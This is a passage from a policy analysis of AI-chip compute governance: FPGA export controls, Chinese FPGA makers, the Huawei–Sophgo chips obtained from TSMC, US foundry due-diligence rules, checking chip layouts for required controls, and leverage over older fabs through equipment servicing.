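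AMD's AI Core chips, which combine an FPGA with an array of small processors called AI Engines, come closer to the AI rule's thresholds. The fastest performs 228 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 1,820 TPP. It would meet the density test if its logic took up less than about 570 square millimetres (1,820 ÷ 3.2), but it would still be exempt if AMD didn't design or market it for data centres.

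Whether an FPGA needs an export licence can also depend on whether it is sold mounted on a card. The Chinese site of element14, an electronics distributor, lists the V80 card under 4A994.l, a lightly controlled class for computers and electronic assemblies. If that classification is correct, a civilian buyer in China could import the card without a licence but would need one for the bare chip. A distributor's listing is not an official ruling, and separate rules on blacklisted and military buyers would still apply. But a regulator who wanted to control FPGAs for AI should probably start by applying the same test to chips and cards.

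### Few makers, many sellers

AMD, which owns Xilinx, and Altera dominate the market for large FPGAs. Lattice, the third big American maker, specialises in small and mid-sized ones. *国产FPGA，机会来了*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese business news site TMTPost, says the three firms have more than 90% of the high-end market. It later gives the same share to Xilinx and Altera alone, so Lattice's share must be small. It also cites a forecast that worldwide sales of all FPGAs will grow from $11.7 billion in 2025 to $19.3 billion in 2030.

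Only a few products are powerful enough to matter much for AI. AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) lists 62 devices in the Versal family. Five have high-bandwidth memory, three others have at least as many multiplier blocks as the V80's chip, and another seven have 300 or more AI Engines. Most of the other 47 are for equipment such as cameras, cars and radios.

The number of logic cells is a poor guide to which devices matter. The VP1902 has more than three times as many logic cells as the V80's chip, but only 6,864 multiplier blocks, compared with 10,848 on the V80's chip. AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC* lists 2,328 general-purpose inputs and outputs, so the VP1902 easily qualifies for control under 3A001.a.7.

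Large FPGAs have so few makers that a government could regulate them by dealing with two companies, both under US law. These companies could record who buys each device, and every Versal chip already has three or five slots for the public keys that a signing scheme would need. Ordinary microcontrollers would be much harder to control because dozens of firms make them.

The devices are harder to control once they reach distributors. DigiKey offers the V80 in its ordinary parts catalogue (*A-V80-P64G-PQ-G*), and AMD lists it at $9,495. At the V80's advertised peak speed, about 200 cards, costing around $1.9 million, would reach the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. A single order of that size would be noticeable, but twenty orders of ten cards from different companies might not be, unless distributors had to report their customers to a central register.

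According to element14, AMD sells its products only for the customer's own use and forbids resale. AMD therefore has grounds to act against a customer it catches reselling, but it has no contract with a second-hand buyer and may never learn of the sale. Old FPGA boards remain useful to a buyer who can't get new ones. The Atlantic Council argues in *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* that export-control debates focus on GPUs, and that supply policy wrongly assumes all chips become obsolete as quickly as the most advanced ones.

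### Evidence from smuggling

Russia is the best-known test of enforcement. Investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine found FPGAs from Xilinx and Altera, despite the sanctions. But many of the Western chips in these weapons are small, old parts that distributors sell in huge numbers. A missile needs only a few of them, and a single parcel can supply a whole production run. These cases show that export controls work poorly against a buyer who needs small quantities of common chips, but they are weaker evidence about a buyer who needs hundreds of V80s.

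AI accelerators are a closer comparison, because they are expensive, come from few makers and get far more attention than FPGAs. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reported "persistent efforts to evade" the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It considered the controls effective but acknowledged that they had not entirely prevented diversion. The smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites suggests that the Bureau understated the amount of diversion.

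If smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of AI chips, they could probably move a few hundred FPGA cards. Buyers have had little reason to seek smuggled FPGAs because GPUs are better value, but that might change if new GPUs had on-chip controls and FPGAs didn't. A licence rule would then raise the price of FPGAs and limit how many an evader could collect, but it would not stop evaders from getting some.

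### The 2026 shortage

FPGAs became hard to get in 2026 for reasons that seem to have little to do with export controls. TMTPost reports that the large makers raised prices by 10% to 20% in March, and that buyers in China generally wait 52 weeks for imported FPGAs. On the spot market, the price of one Xilinx-type part rose from 220 to 850 yuan during the year, and that of an Altera-type part rose from 120 to 1,200 yuan.

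The article wrongly attributes several Altera families, including Stratix and Agilex, to Xilinx. It also describes the two spot prices as rising 7 to 10 times, when the first rose less than fourfold. The waits and spot prices come from an unnamed dealer. The reported trend is believable, but the exact figures may not be representative.

TMTPost blames the shortage on demand from AI data centres, which use FPGAs to manage data moving between GPUs, and on makers favouring their most profitable products. It says Xilinx moved 70% to 80% of its advanced production capacity to FPGAs for AI in 2025. The shortage therefore mainly affects ordinary parts for factories, cars and telecoms. The V80 seems to have been easier to get, as AMD still listed a 10-week wait for it in June.

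The parts in the dealer's examples cost under $200 even after the price rises, so they are almost certainly far too small to be covered by 3A001.a.7. Their scarcity is therefore not evidence that export controls work, but it did give Chinese manufacturers a strong commercial reason to try local FPGAs, regardless of US policy.

### China's makers

The four best-known Chinese makers are Fudan Microelectronics, Pango, Anlogic and Gowin. The table uses TMTPost's figures for the first three. The logic-cell counts are only roughly comparable.

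| Maker | Process | Largest device, logic cells | How many times larger the VP1902 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD (VP1902) | 7 nm | 18.5 million | – |
| Fudan Microelectronics | Mainly 28 nm, with a newer line between 10 and 19 nm | 4 million | 4.6 |
| Pango | 28 to 40 nm, with a newer advanced line | 1.3 million | 14 |
| Anlogic | 55 and 28 nm, with a newer advanced line | Not given | – |
| Gowin | 22 nm for its larger devices | 138,000 | 134 |

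Fudan's figure may overstate how advanced the company is. TMTPost also calls Pango's 1.3-million-cell family the most advanced Chinese-owned FPGA in mass production, which suggests that Fudan's largest device isn't yet selling in volume. If that device works as described, it has about 70% as many logic cells as the V80's chip.

The gap in data speed is just as important. Fudan's fastest transceivers run at 32 gigabits per second, compared with 112 for AMD's. Sixteen of Fudan's would together still exceed the US limit of 500 gigabits per second, so a Chinese chip could belong in the same class as the American ones that need a licence. The lack of high-bandwidth memory would probably be a bigger handicap for running language models. TMTPost doesn't mention such memory for any Chinese FPGA.

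The clearest evidence of commercial scale comes from Anlogic, which has shipped more than 200 million chips in total. Most of these must be small, cheap devices. The company also makes a 28-nanometre FPGA in volume on a Chinese process, and a version of one newer family has passed tests for use in cars. TMTPost says Chinese makers mostly use foundries that are in China or otherwise safe from disruption. The larger devices need advanced processes, and US rules on foundries and chipmaking equipment make production on those processes harder.

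### Scarcity or substitution

The more favourable reading of this history is that licensing has kept the largest FPGAs scarce in China, leaving local makers with the less demanding part of the market. The other is that controls have helped create suppliers that Western governments can't influence. Ahmed (2026), in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*, takes the second view of chip controls in general, and warns that they encourage China and Russia to trade with each other.

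Under the second reading, Chinese makers would gain most where exporters need licences, but they have done best with smaller chips that most Chinese buyers can import freely. This is only modest evidence against the reading, because large FPGAs are also the hardest to make. The timing doesn't fully fit either, since Pango took more than ten years to build its range and began well before the AI-chip controls of October 2022. TMTPost attributes the recent opportunity to high prices and long waits.

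Controls have probably helped to keep the largest devices scarce, while the shortage and a long push for self-sufficiency explain more of Chinese makers' growth in smaller ones. Better data could settle the question. If licensing causes the scarcity, the data would show the Commerce Department refusing or delaying many applications under 3A001.a.7, and chips like the VP1902 costing much more in China than elsewhere. If controls are driving substitution, the data would show Chinese firms replacing large American FPGAs with domestic ones even when they could get a licence.

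When the shortage ends, it will become clearer whether Chinese FPGA makers can keep their new customers. TMTPost expects many to stay, because changing suppliers means redesigning the circuit board and adapting the software. In that case, a temporary shortage will have created lasting competitors to AMD and Altera without any change in export law. If the customers return to the two American firms, those firms have a stronger hold on the market than this year's sales suggest.

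A Chinese state project that wanted AI computing without on-chip controls would get far more from Huawei's AI chips than from Chinese FPGAs. The bigger concern is a small group outside China, which might turn to a Chinese FPGA if GPUs and American FPGAs both had controls and it was the easiest uncontrolled device to buy. Pango is developing a family of larger FPGAs, Visto-3, partly for testing processor designs before manufacture, which is also the VP1902's main use. Chinese chip designers need that capability and may accept a slower product to get it, so Visto-3's sales would be an early sign of whether local makers can also replace the largest American devices.

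## Foundry checks on customers and chip layouts

Anyone who orders a custom chip has to give the foundry the chip's complete layout, so the foundry is well placed to notice a forbidden design. Since January 2025, US rules have required foundries to vet some of their customers. But the rules cover only chips made on 16/14-nanometre or newer processes, and they depend on who designed the chip and how many transistors it has, not on what its circuits do. Similar checks could work for large 28-nanometre chips, but only at foundries that agree to do them.

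### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

US sanctions bar Huawei from buying chips from TSMC. But in 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had made the chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters' sources, cited by TechSpot, said Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which submitted it to TSMC as its own. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict.

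Huawei probably got between two and three million chips from TSMC. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the number was nearly 3 million. If each chip performs about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a typical figure for the 910B, two million match the peak speed of about 600,000 H100s. That is almost 800 times the data-centre threshold in the US remote-access rule.

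It is unclear whether TSMC has paid any penalty. In April 2025 Reuters reported that it might have to pay $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million. Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* notes that Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable". But in a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren still cited only the report of a possible fine.

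Huawei still had the chips it had already obtained when Sophgo was cut off. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had found TSMC-made chips in several samples of the Ascend 910C, a later model. A foundry check is therefore most useful before production starts.

TSMC might have been able to catch Sophgo's order by comparing the chip's layout with that of the original Ascend 910. TSMC had manufactured the 910, and Sophgo's chip closely resembled it.

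### The rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, as Alper reported for Reuters. Until then, foundries had mainly relied on a list of warning signs, such as a chip having more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Under the new rule, a foundry must treat a chip as a controlled AI chip unless it has specific evidence that the chip isn't one.

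The rule covers logic chips, such as processors, made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process. It also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the upright kind that foundries adopted after 28 nanometres. It does not cover ordinary chips from older fabs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every covered chip belongs in entry 3A090.a, the most strictly controlled class of AI chip, and is for data centres. The foundry or packaging firm must follow the licensing rules for that class unless it overcomes the presumption.

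One way is to show that the Bureau has approved the designer. The Bureau listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, after reviewing their ownership, export record and history of buying advanced chips. A company cannot join the list if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

Designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries can instead get temporary "authorised" status. They must have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and must agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to the US government. The status was due to end in April 2026 for companies that had not applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly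 to give officials more time to process applications. After that, an applicant can remain authorised for only 180 days.

The original rule also let other designers rely on a transistor count. If the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it could certify that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging firms could do the same. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The Bureau's explanation gives no figure for 2028.)

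Nobody has to count individual transistors. The foundry uses

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre for the process × chip area,

and adds the results for all the chips in the package. This stops a designer from dividing a large processor into several small chips that each pass separately and then joining them in one package.

The foundry also completes a vetting form for each authorised designer. The form asks whether the company is genuine, whether it or anyone else in the transaction is on a US blacklist, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. If the foundry finds a warning sign it can't explain, it must investigate further before going ahead. Every quarter, it sends the Bureau the forms, along with the designer's contact details, the product names and the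 quantities sold. The first reports were due in May 2025. The Bureau put this duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while many more companies design or package them.

The form would catch a crude shell company more easily than a firm like Sophgo, which had real products and ties to the mining-chip maker Bitmain. Sophgo's nationality would have been a bigger obstacle, because a Chinese company could not have become an approved or authorised designer. TSMC also could not have certified the transistor count of a package that someone else assembled later. The rule would probably have stopped the original scheme, but a similar company in Taiwan or Europe with a hidden Chinese backer might still have got through.

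### Eighteen months of doubt

The presumption mattered only if a presumed AI chip needed a licence. For most of the world, that requirement came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued that this had unintentionally made the foundry rule ineffective, and that TSMC could again make advanced chips for an unvetted company in a third country, as it had for Sophgo. According to the letter, the head of the Bureau had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would break the law, but had not confirmed that the Bureau was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

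John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was more cautious. In August 2026, he described the position as ambiguous and said many companies already seemed to treat the rule as still in force (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He wanted the Bureau to confirm that it was before anyone adopted the looser reading or used it as a defence. The Miami Herald reported that two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, had raised a related concern in June about custom chips for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries.

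Moolenaar's account is probably closer to what foundries were doing, since a large company has good reason to avoid relying on a legal gap after a case like Sophgo's. But neither letter shows how many chips, if any, got through the gap.

### The revision of November 2026

The Bureau formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and tightened the foundry rule at the same time. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule keeps the worldwide reach of US controls on foreign-made AI chips.

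The main change restricts who can use the transistor count. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a report in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews, designers can no longer use it if they or their ultimate parent are based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a high risk of diversion. ETNews says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the limit.

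| Way to overcome the presumption | Under the 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Companies the Bureau has vetted, none with a Chinese parent | Still available |
| Authorised designer | Companies from Taiwan and listed countries, with quarterly reports | Still available, but the application deadline is 31 December |
| Foundry packages the chip and certifies the transistor count | Open to other designers | Closed to designers from China, Russia, the five added countries and others |
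| Approved packaging firm certifies the transistor count | Open to other designers | Closed to the same designers |

A company in Singapore can still apply to become an approved designer, but a Chinese company can't, so it needs an individual licence unless an exception applies.

TSMC reacted within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says the company halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. Samsung also reportedly suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. ETNews reported concern that the rule would hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms, six of which are on the approved list.

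TSMC also told its staff to examine customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders from Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and from intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and elsewhere.

Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC has thus extended a simple technical check to mature processes, where the US presumption doesn't apply. But these conditions would not exclude the 28-nanometre training chip described earlier, which could work with ordinary graphics memory.

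The ban on advanced packaging may also be hard to enforce, because a Chinese customer could receive bare chips from TSMC and have them packaged in China. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reports that China's largest packaging companies, specialist firms and start-ups are developing advanced packaging for AI and other high-performance chips. TSMC's questions about packaging firms should help, but only if the customer answers truthfully or TSMC can check the answers.

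### Why the rule counts transistors

The Bureau found several reasons a foundry might misjudge a chip's performance. A customer can lie about it. The old warning sign of 50 billion transistors was too high, because a chip with fewer can still exceed the AI-chip threshold. If another firm does the packaging, the foundry may not know how many chips will end up in one processor.

Even a foundry that does its own packaging may have trouble determining a chip's performance. Contracts can forbid it from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and the Bureau says performance can be difficult to work out from the file anyway. But a foundry always knows which process it is using. It can calculate the transistor count from the chip's area and confirm with the packaging firm how many chips go into the package.

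This makes the rule easy to apply, but transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance. Many large processors for laptops and servers have more than 30 billion transistors but cannot substitute for an H100. The list of approved designers resolves most of these false alarms.

The opposite error matters more for an AI agreement. Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre AI chip, has about 21 billion transistors. It would pass the transistor count, which is the correct result under the export rules because the chip is too slow to fall under 3A090. Yet about 6,300 V100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a year. An agreement concerned with total computing would need to limit how many such chips a customer could buy, as well as how powerful each chip could be.

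Testing the finished chip is another way to check performance, and US law already requires it for some exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires independent testing in the United States before an exporter can send certain AI chips to China under a more lenient licensing policy. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch but must choose the sample itself, and no company headquartered in China may control the laboratory.

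Testing a chip doesn't require interpreting its layout, but it happens after the foundry has made the chips. It also requires working software for the chip, which an evader would have no reason to supply. So testing works better for confirming an honest company's figures than for investigating an unknown chip.

### What a layout shows

Foundries already run software on every layout they receive to find shapes that break the manufacturing rules or are likely to print badly. Many licensed circuit blocks also contain identifying tags, which help foundries and licensors calculate royalties. None of these checks requires the foundry to understand what the whole chip does.

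Some features would still be easy to recognise:

- Memory consists of the same tiny cell repeated millions of times. Designers usually use the foundry's own version of the cell, so software could find it and estimate the total capacity.
- Connections to high-bandwidth memory need a very dense pattern of contacts, and fast links to other chips need distinctive analogue circuits, usually near the edge. These circuits are often licensed blocks with tags.
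- A grid of multiply-add units repeats one circuit thousands of times. Large grids often remain visible as repeated blocks, although design software can scatter the gates of each unit.

The hard part is converting these features into a performance figure. At an assumed 700 MHz, a 28-nanometre chip that performs 38 trillion operations per second would need

38 × 10^12 ÷ (2 × 700 × 10^6) ≈ 27,000 multiply-add units.

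A checker might count the units correctly but misjudge the chip's speed, because the clock rate depends partly on the voltage and cooling the owner chooses. At 500 MHz, the same chip would perform only 27 trillion operations per second. A regulator could avoid this by basing the limit on the number of units, or by assuming the fastest clock rate the process plausibly allows.

A chip's purpose is harder to establish than its speed because, as with FPGA designs, chips for radio and video also use many multipliers. Even the layout of a large FPGA would look suspicious, because it has thousands of multiplier blocks. But custom chips with tens of thousands of multipliers are far rarer than FPGA bitstreams, so experts could examine each chip's layout.

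A foundry can use standard design tools to extract a chip's transistors and connections from the customer's layout file. Designers use the same method to confirm that a layout matches the intended circuit. A foundry could therefore obtain a reliable list of gates and connections with fairly little effort, whereas people who reverse-engineer a finished chip have to photograph it layer by layer and reconstruct its circuits.

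Working out what those gates do is much less reliable. The scanners that researchers tested on FPGA designs did not check for AI work, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a checker would recognise an AI chip, especially one whose designer had tried to disguise it.

A foundry could more easily compare new layouts with old ones, searching for large blocks that match chips from blacklisted companies. This would work best against someone who submits a copied or lightly modified chip, as Sophgo apparently did. It would work less well on an open core, because design software can produce very different layouts from the same source code. Foundries would also need their customers' permission, or a legal duty, to check one customer's layout against another's.

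### Checking for a required control

If the law required an on-chip control, a checker would have to determine whether a chip needed the control and whether it had one that worked. A rule could settle the first question by size, requiring the control in every chip above a certain area, or with more than a certain number of multiply-add units, unless the designer obtained an exemption. This would work like the US presumption, and the checker would not have to prove that a chip was for AI.

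If every designer had to use the same ready-made block, software could find the control fairly easily by searching the layout for an exact match. Petrie's off-switch, for example, would repeat the same security block thousands of times across a chip, and the public key for checking licences would also be visible in the layout. A missing block or a different key would be clear evidence that something was wrong.

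Showing that the blocks work is harder. The checker would have to trace the wires from each block and confirm that the logic the block controls stops when the usage allowance reaches zero. Chip designers already use mathematical tools to prove such properties of small circuits. For a large chip, the regulator would need the designer to supply the source code and mark which logic each block controls.

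Ruling out a way around the blocks would be harder still, because the designer could include duplicate circuits that do the same work without any control. A checker would have to examine the whole chip, not just the area near the blocks. The same multiplier count could help, because a duplicate large enough to matter for AI would contain thousands of extra multiply-add units. If each block controlled a known number of units, the checker could look for any left over.

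Checking the layout would not cover secret keys and firmware, which are added later, so officials would also have to inspect those steps. If they didn't trust the foundry, they would need to take sample chips apart and compare them with the approved layout. This would be easier for 28-nanometre chips than for advanced ones because the features are larger.

### Extending the checks to older processes

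The 30-billion-transistor limit would be useless at 28 nanometres. At the density of Nvidia's Titan X, about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip with 30 billion transistors would take up about 2,250 square millimetres, nearly three times the area of an H100. The limit would have to be about 4 billion to catch a chip like Google's first TPU, which has an area of at most 330 square millimetres, but that would also catch many graphics, networking and programmable chips.

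Vetting every designer would be impractical. TSMC alone makes about 12,000 products a year for around 500 customers, and many mature-node designers use other foundries. The US approval system is already slow, even though it handles far fewer companies. When the Bureau postponed its April deadline by about eight months, it expected the extra time to result in only 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

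Reviewing only large chips would make the task manageable, because most mature-node chips are small parts such as microcontrollers, power regulators and display drivers. Suppose foundries worldwide received 5,000 new mature-node layouts a year and 5% were large enough to need a review. If each of those 250 reviews took two engineers two weeks, the work would occupy a little over 20 engineers full-time. These numbers are only illustrative, but a shortage of reviewers probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

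Each review would take four engineer-weeks and cost $20,000, at $5,000 per week. That is 1% of the price of a 28-nanometre mask set, but more than half the price of a 180-nanometre one. Reviewing designs at 180 nanometres would also achieve little, since even at 130 nanometres a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 28,000 wafers. Regulators could review layouts from 28 to perhaps 65 nanometres and, at older nodes, look only for very large orders.

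An evader could try to stay below the size limit by using many small chips. If the 28-nanometre training chip had to be a tenth of the size, a 10^25 run would take about 210,000 chips instead of 21,000. The smaller chips would need about the same number of wafers but many more links between them, and those links were already the hardest part of the project. Reviewers could also add up the silicon that each customer ordered. This would work well for the EU's threshold, which requires about 400 wafers, but poorly for the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, which requires only eight or nine, because orders that small are common.

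Shuttles would need separate treatment because the foundry deals with the broker, not with each designer. Brokers already collect and check the layouts, so they could also verify their customers' identities. Reviewing every small design would achieve little, because designs like Tiny Tapeout's are far too small to matter for AI. Larger prototypes deserve more attention because the customer may later order thousands of chips. Reviewing them could give regulators several months' warning, although some companies, like BitFury, go straight to production.

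Designers already trust the foundry with their confidential layouts, but some would object to sharing them with a government, particularly a foreign one. The foundry could instead run the regulator's software on its own computers and report only the results, such as the chip's area, its number of multipliers and whether it had the required control. Officials would then need a way to check that the foundry had run the software on the real layout file.

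Many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the requested sequence, which they compare with lists of genes for toxins and genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria. If foundries kept a similar list of forbidden chip layouts, it would be much less complete, because engineers can build the same AI accelerator in countless ways. But a foundry has time to investigate an order properly, because a large chip costs millions of dollars and takes months to make. DNA companies handle a huge number of cheap orders and have to screen them quickly and automatically.

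Both systems are weak if some suppliers don't take part. At advanced nodes, US law can reach the few companies that make most of the chips that matter. But China has many mature fabs, including those of SMIC and Hua Hong, and is building more. If TSMC and its Western competitors began to review 28-nanometre layouts and Chinese foundries did not, a Chinese designer would order at home. A foreign company could also use a Chinese foundry, though it would risk US sanctions if anyone discovered the chip's purpose. The scheme would still hinder small groups and companies outside China, but it would have little effect on a state with its own fabs unless that state agreed to inspections.

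## Equipment servicing as leverage over older fabs

Few Chinese foundries would volunteer for layout checks, but many of their most important machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States and need constant maintenance. Those countries' governments could make the maintenance conditional on a fab's cooperation. A commercial fab would have a lot to lose by refusing. But the threat would do little to stop a state that wanted a few hundred wafers of AI chips, because even a badly run-down fab could probably make that many.

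### Many fabs, few toolmakers

Hundreds of mature fabs operate across China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, South-East Asia, Europe and the United States, while fewer than two dozen fabs made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. The count of mature fabs depends on whether it includes plants that make only sensors or power devices.

China is the most important case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, a 2024 policy memo, put China's share of the world's logic chip capacity at 30% and cited a projection of 39% by 2027. China makes relatively few advanced chips, so most of this capacity must use older processes. The memo estimated that if China took over Taiwan, it could control 60% of the world's chip production at 20 to 45 nanometres by 2027.

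Almost every fab buys its lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, from ASML in the Netherlands or from Nikon or Canon in Japan. ASML dominates the market for the type needed to make 28-nanometre chips. Regulators could deal with these three toolmakers even if they could not monitor hundreds of fabs.

### Why a lithography machine needs its maker

A lithography machine shines light through a mask and a large lens onto the wafer. Mature fabs use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most precise DUV machines, called immersion machines, use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to make finer patterns. Fabs generally need immersion for the finest layers of chips at about 45 nanometres and below, but can make older chips with dry machines. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML has never shipped to China.

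Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. Wear, vibration and small temperature changes disturb the alignment, so engineers have to keep recalibrating the chipmaking machines. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, station full-time staff at fabs to recalibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts.

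Some of the parts have very few suppliers. The laser that produces the light wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. Another 2024 memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*, says only the German firm Zeiss can make the lenses. It proposes withholding such parts from SMIC, China's largest foundry.

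### What happens when service stops

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect China's most advanced fabs to lose the use of their foreign tools within a year if servicing stops. It doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire Chinese engineers for their work in China and subcontract some of it. If the foreign companies left, the fabs could offer these people higher salaries to stay. ChinaTalk thinks getting parts would be a bigger problem than keeping engineers, but says nobody really knows how a servicing cutoff would turn out.

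The closest thing to a test of this leverage began in October 2022, when new US rules restricted Americans' support for advanced Chinese fabs. US toolmakers, including Lam Research and KLA, withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. Nobody seems to have published figures on how its output or yield changed. But YMTC kept operating, and the Federation's second memo said in 2024 that the company could make 232-layer flash memory as good as the best American and Korean products, at a lower cost.

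This is only weak evidence about what would happen without ASML. The American firms mainly supply etching, deposition and inspection tools, some of which have Chinese or Japanese substitutes. The Netherlands and Japan still allowed their companies to service machines in China.

Suppose the pessimists are right and a fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month loses 90% of its output. It could still make 4,000 a month. The 28-nanometre training chips needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year would take about 400. If each wafer had to go through an immersion machine 12 times, and the machine handled 200 wafers an hour, the order would need

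400 × 12 ÷ 200 = 24 hours

on a single machine. The fab would also need at least one working machine for every other step, and poor yields might multiply the number of wafers several times. Even so, a fab would have to stop almost completely before it became unable to fill such an order.

The owner would notice the damage much sooner. At $4,500 per wafer, 40,000 wafers a month bring in $180 million, while the AI order would bring in $1.8 million. A commercial foundry that understood the risk would have no reason to accept the order. The leverage from servicing therefore comes mainly from the threat to the fab's ordinary business, and much less from making AI chips physically impossible to produce.

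### What the rules cover in December 2026

Existing rules concentrate on advanced chips. The table combines TrendForce's summary of the three countries' export controls with ChinaTalk's account of servicing.

| Country | Sales to China | Servicing in China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Restricts equipment for advanced logic and memory, with stricter rules for certain companies and fabs | Barred at advanced fabs |
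| Netherlands | Bans EUV machines and requires licences for the better immersion machines | Allowed |
| Japan | Controls 23 categories of advanced equipment | Allowed |

The Dutch rules leave China some capable machines. In April 2026 Asia Times reported that the Dutch government had revoked licences for two of ASML's newer immersion models by January 2024, and that the status of a third was unclear. The older NXT:1980 series can make 7- to 10-nanometre chips if the fab prints some layers in several passes. A fab can therefore buy a machine for 28-nanometre work and later use it to make much more advanced chips. This is one reason some US lawmakers want to restrict all immersion machines.

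Their bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt US restrictions and apply American controls to those allies' equipment if they refused. US officials could claim this power because the machines contain or depend on American technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it.

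The committee had already softened the bill. The table compares the *MATCH Act* as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the substitute text in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Provision | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip plants under the strictest rules | Advanced fabs, and all plants of SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, Huawei and the foundry Hua Hong | Advanced fabs, and plants of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT that US rules already restrict |
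| Servicing at those plants | Needs a licence, which officials would refuse | Needs a licence, with no set policy of refusal |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 more | 240 days, plus up to 60 more |

The changes matter for older fabs because Hua Hong mostly makes mature-node chips, and the original bill would have cut off many ordinary production lines based on who owned them. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the changes to objections from allies and US technology companies, and adds that the bill still restricted immersion machines throughout China.

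The substitute may still apply to mature fabs, because its definition of "countrywide controls" includes a licence requirement for servicing key equipment anywhere in China. Read literally, the requirement would cover immersion machines at any Chinese-owned fab, even one that made only 28-nanometre chips. Existing foreign-owned fabs would be exempt. Dry machines would be covered only if they fell under another listed category or officials decided that China had no comparable product in volume. Servicing includes remote help, software updates and training. The Commerce Department would have to write the regulations and might interpret the requirement more narrowly.

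American Compass says the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contains a tougher version of the measure, and a summary from Senate Democrats describes a countrywide ban on selling immersion machines for both "advanced and legacy chips". Tim Scott's endorsement in early December seemed to remove an obstacle, but on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until the following year. For now, Dutch and Japanese engineers can keep working at Chinese fabs.

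### How long the leverage would last

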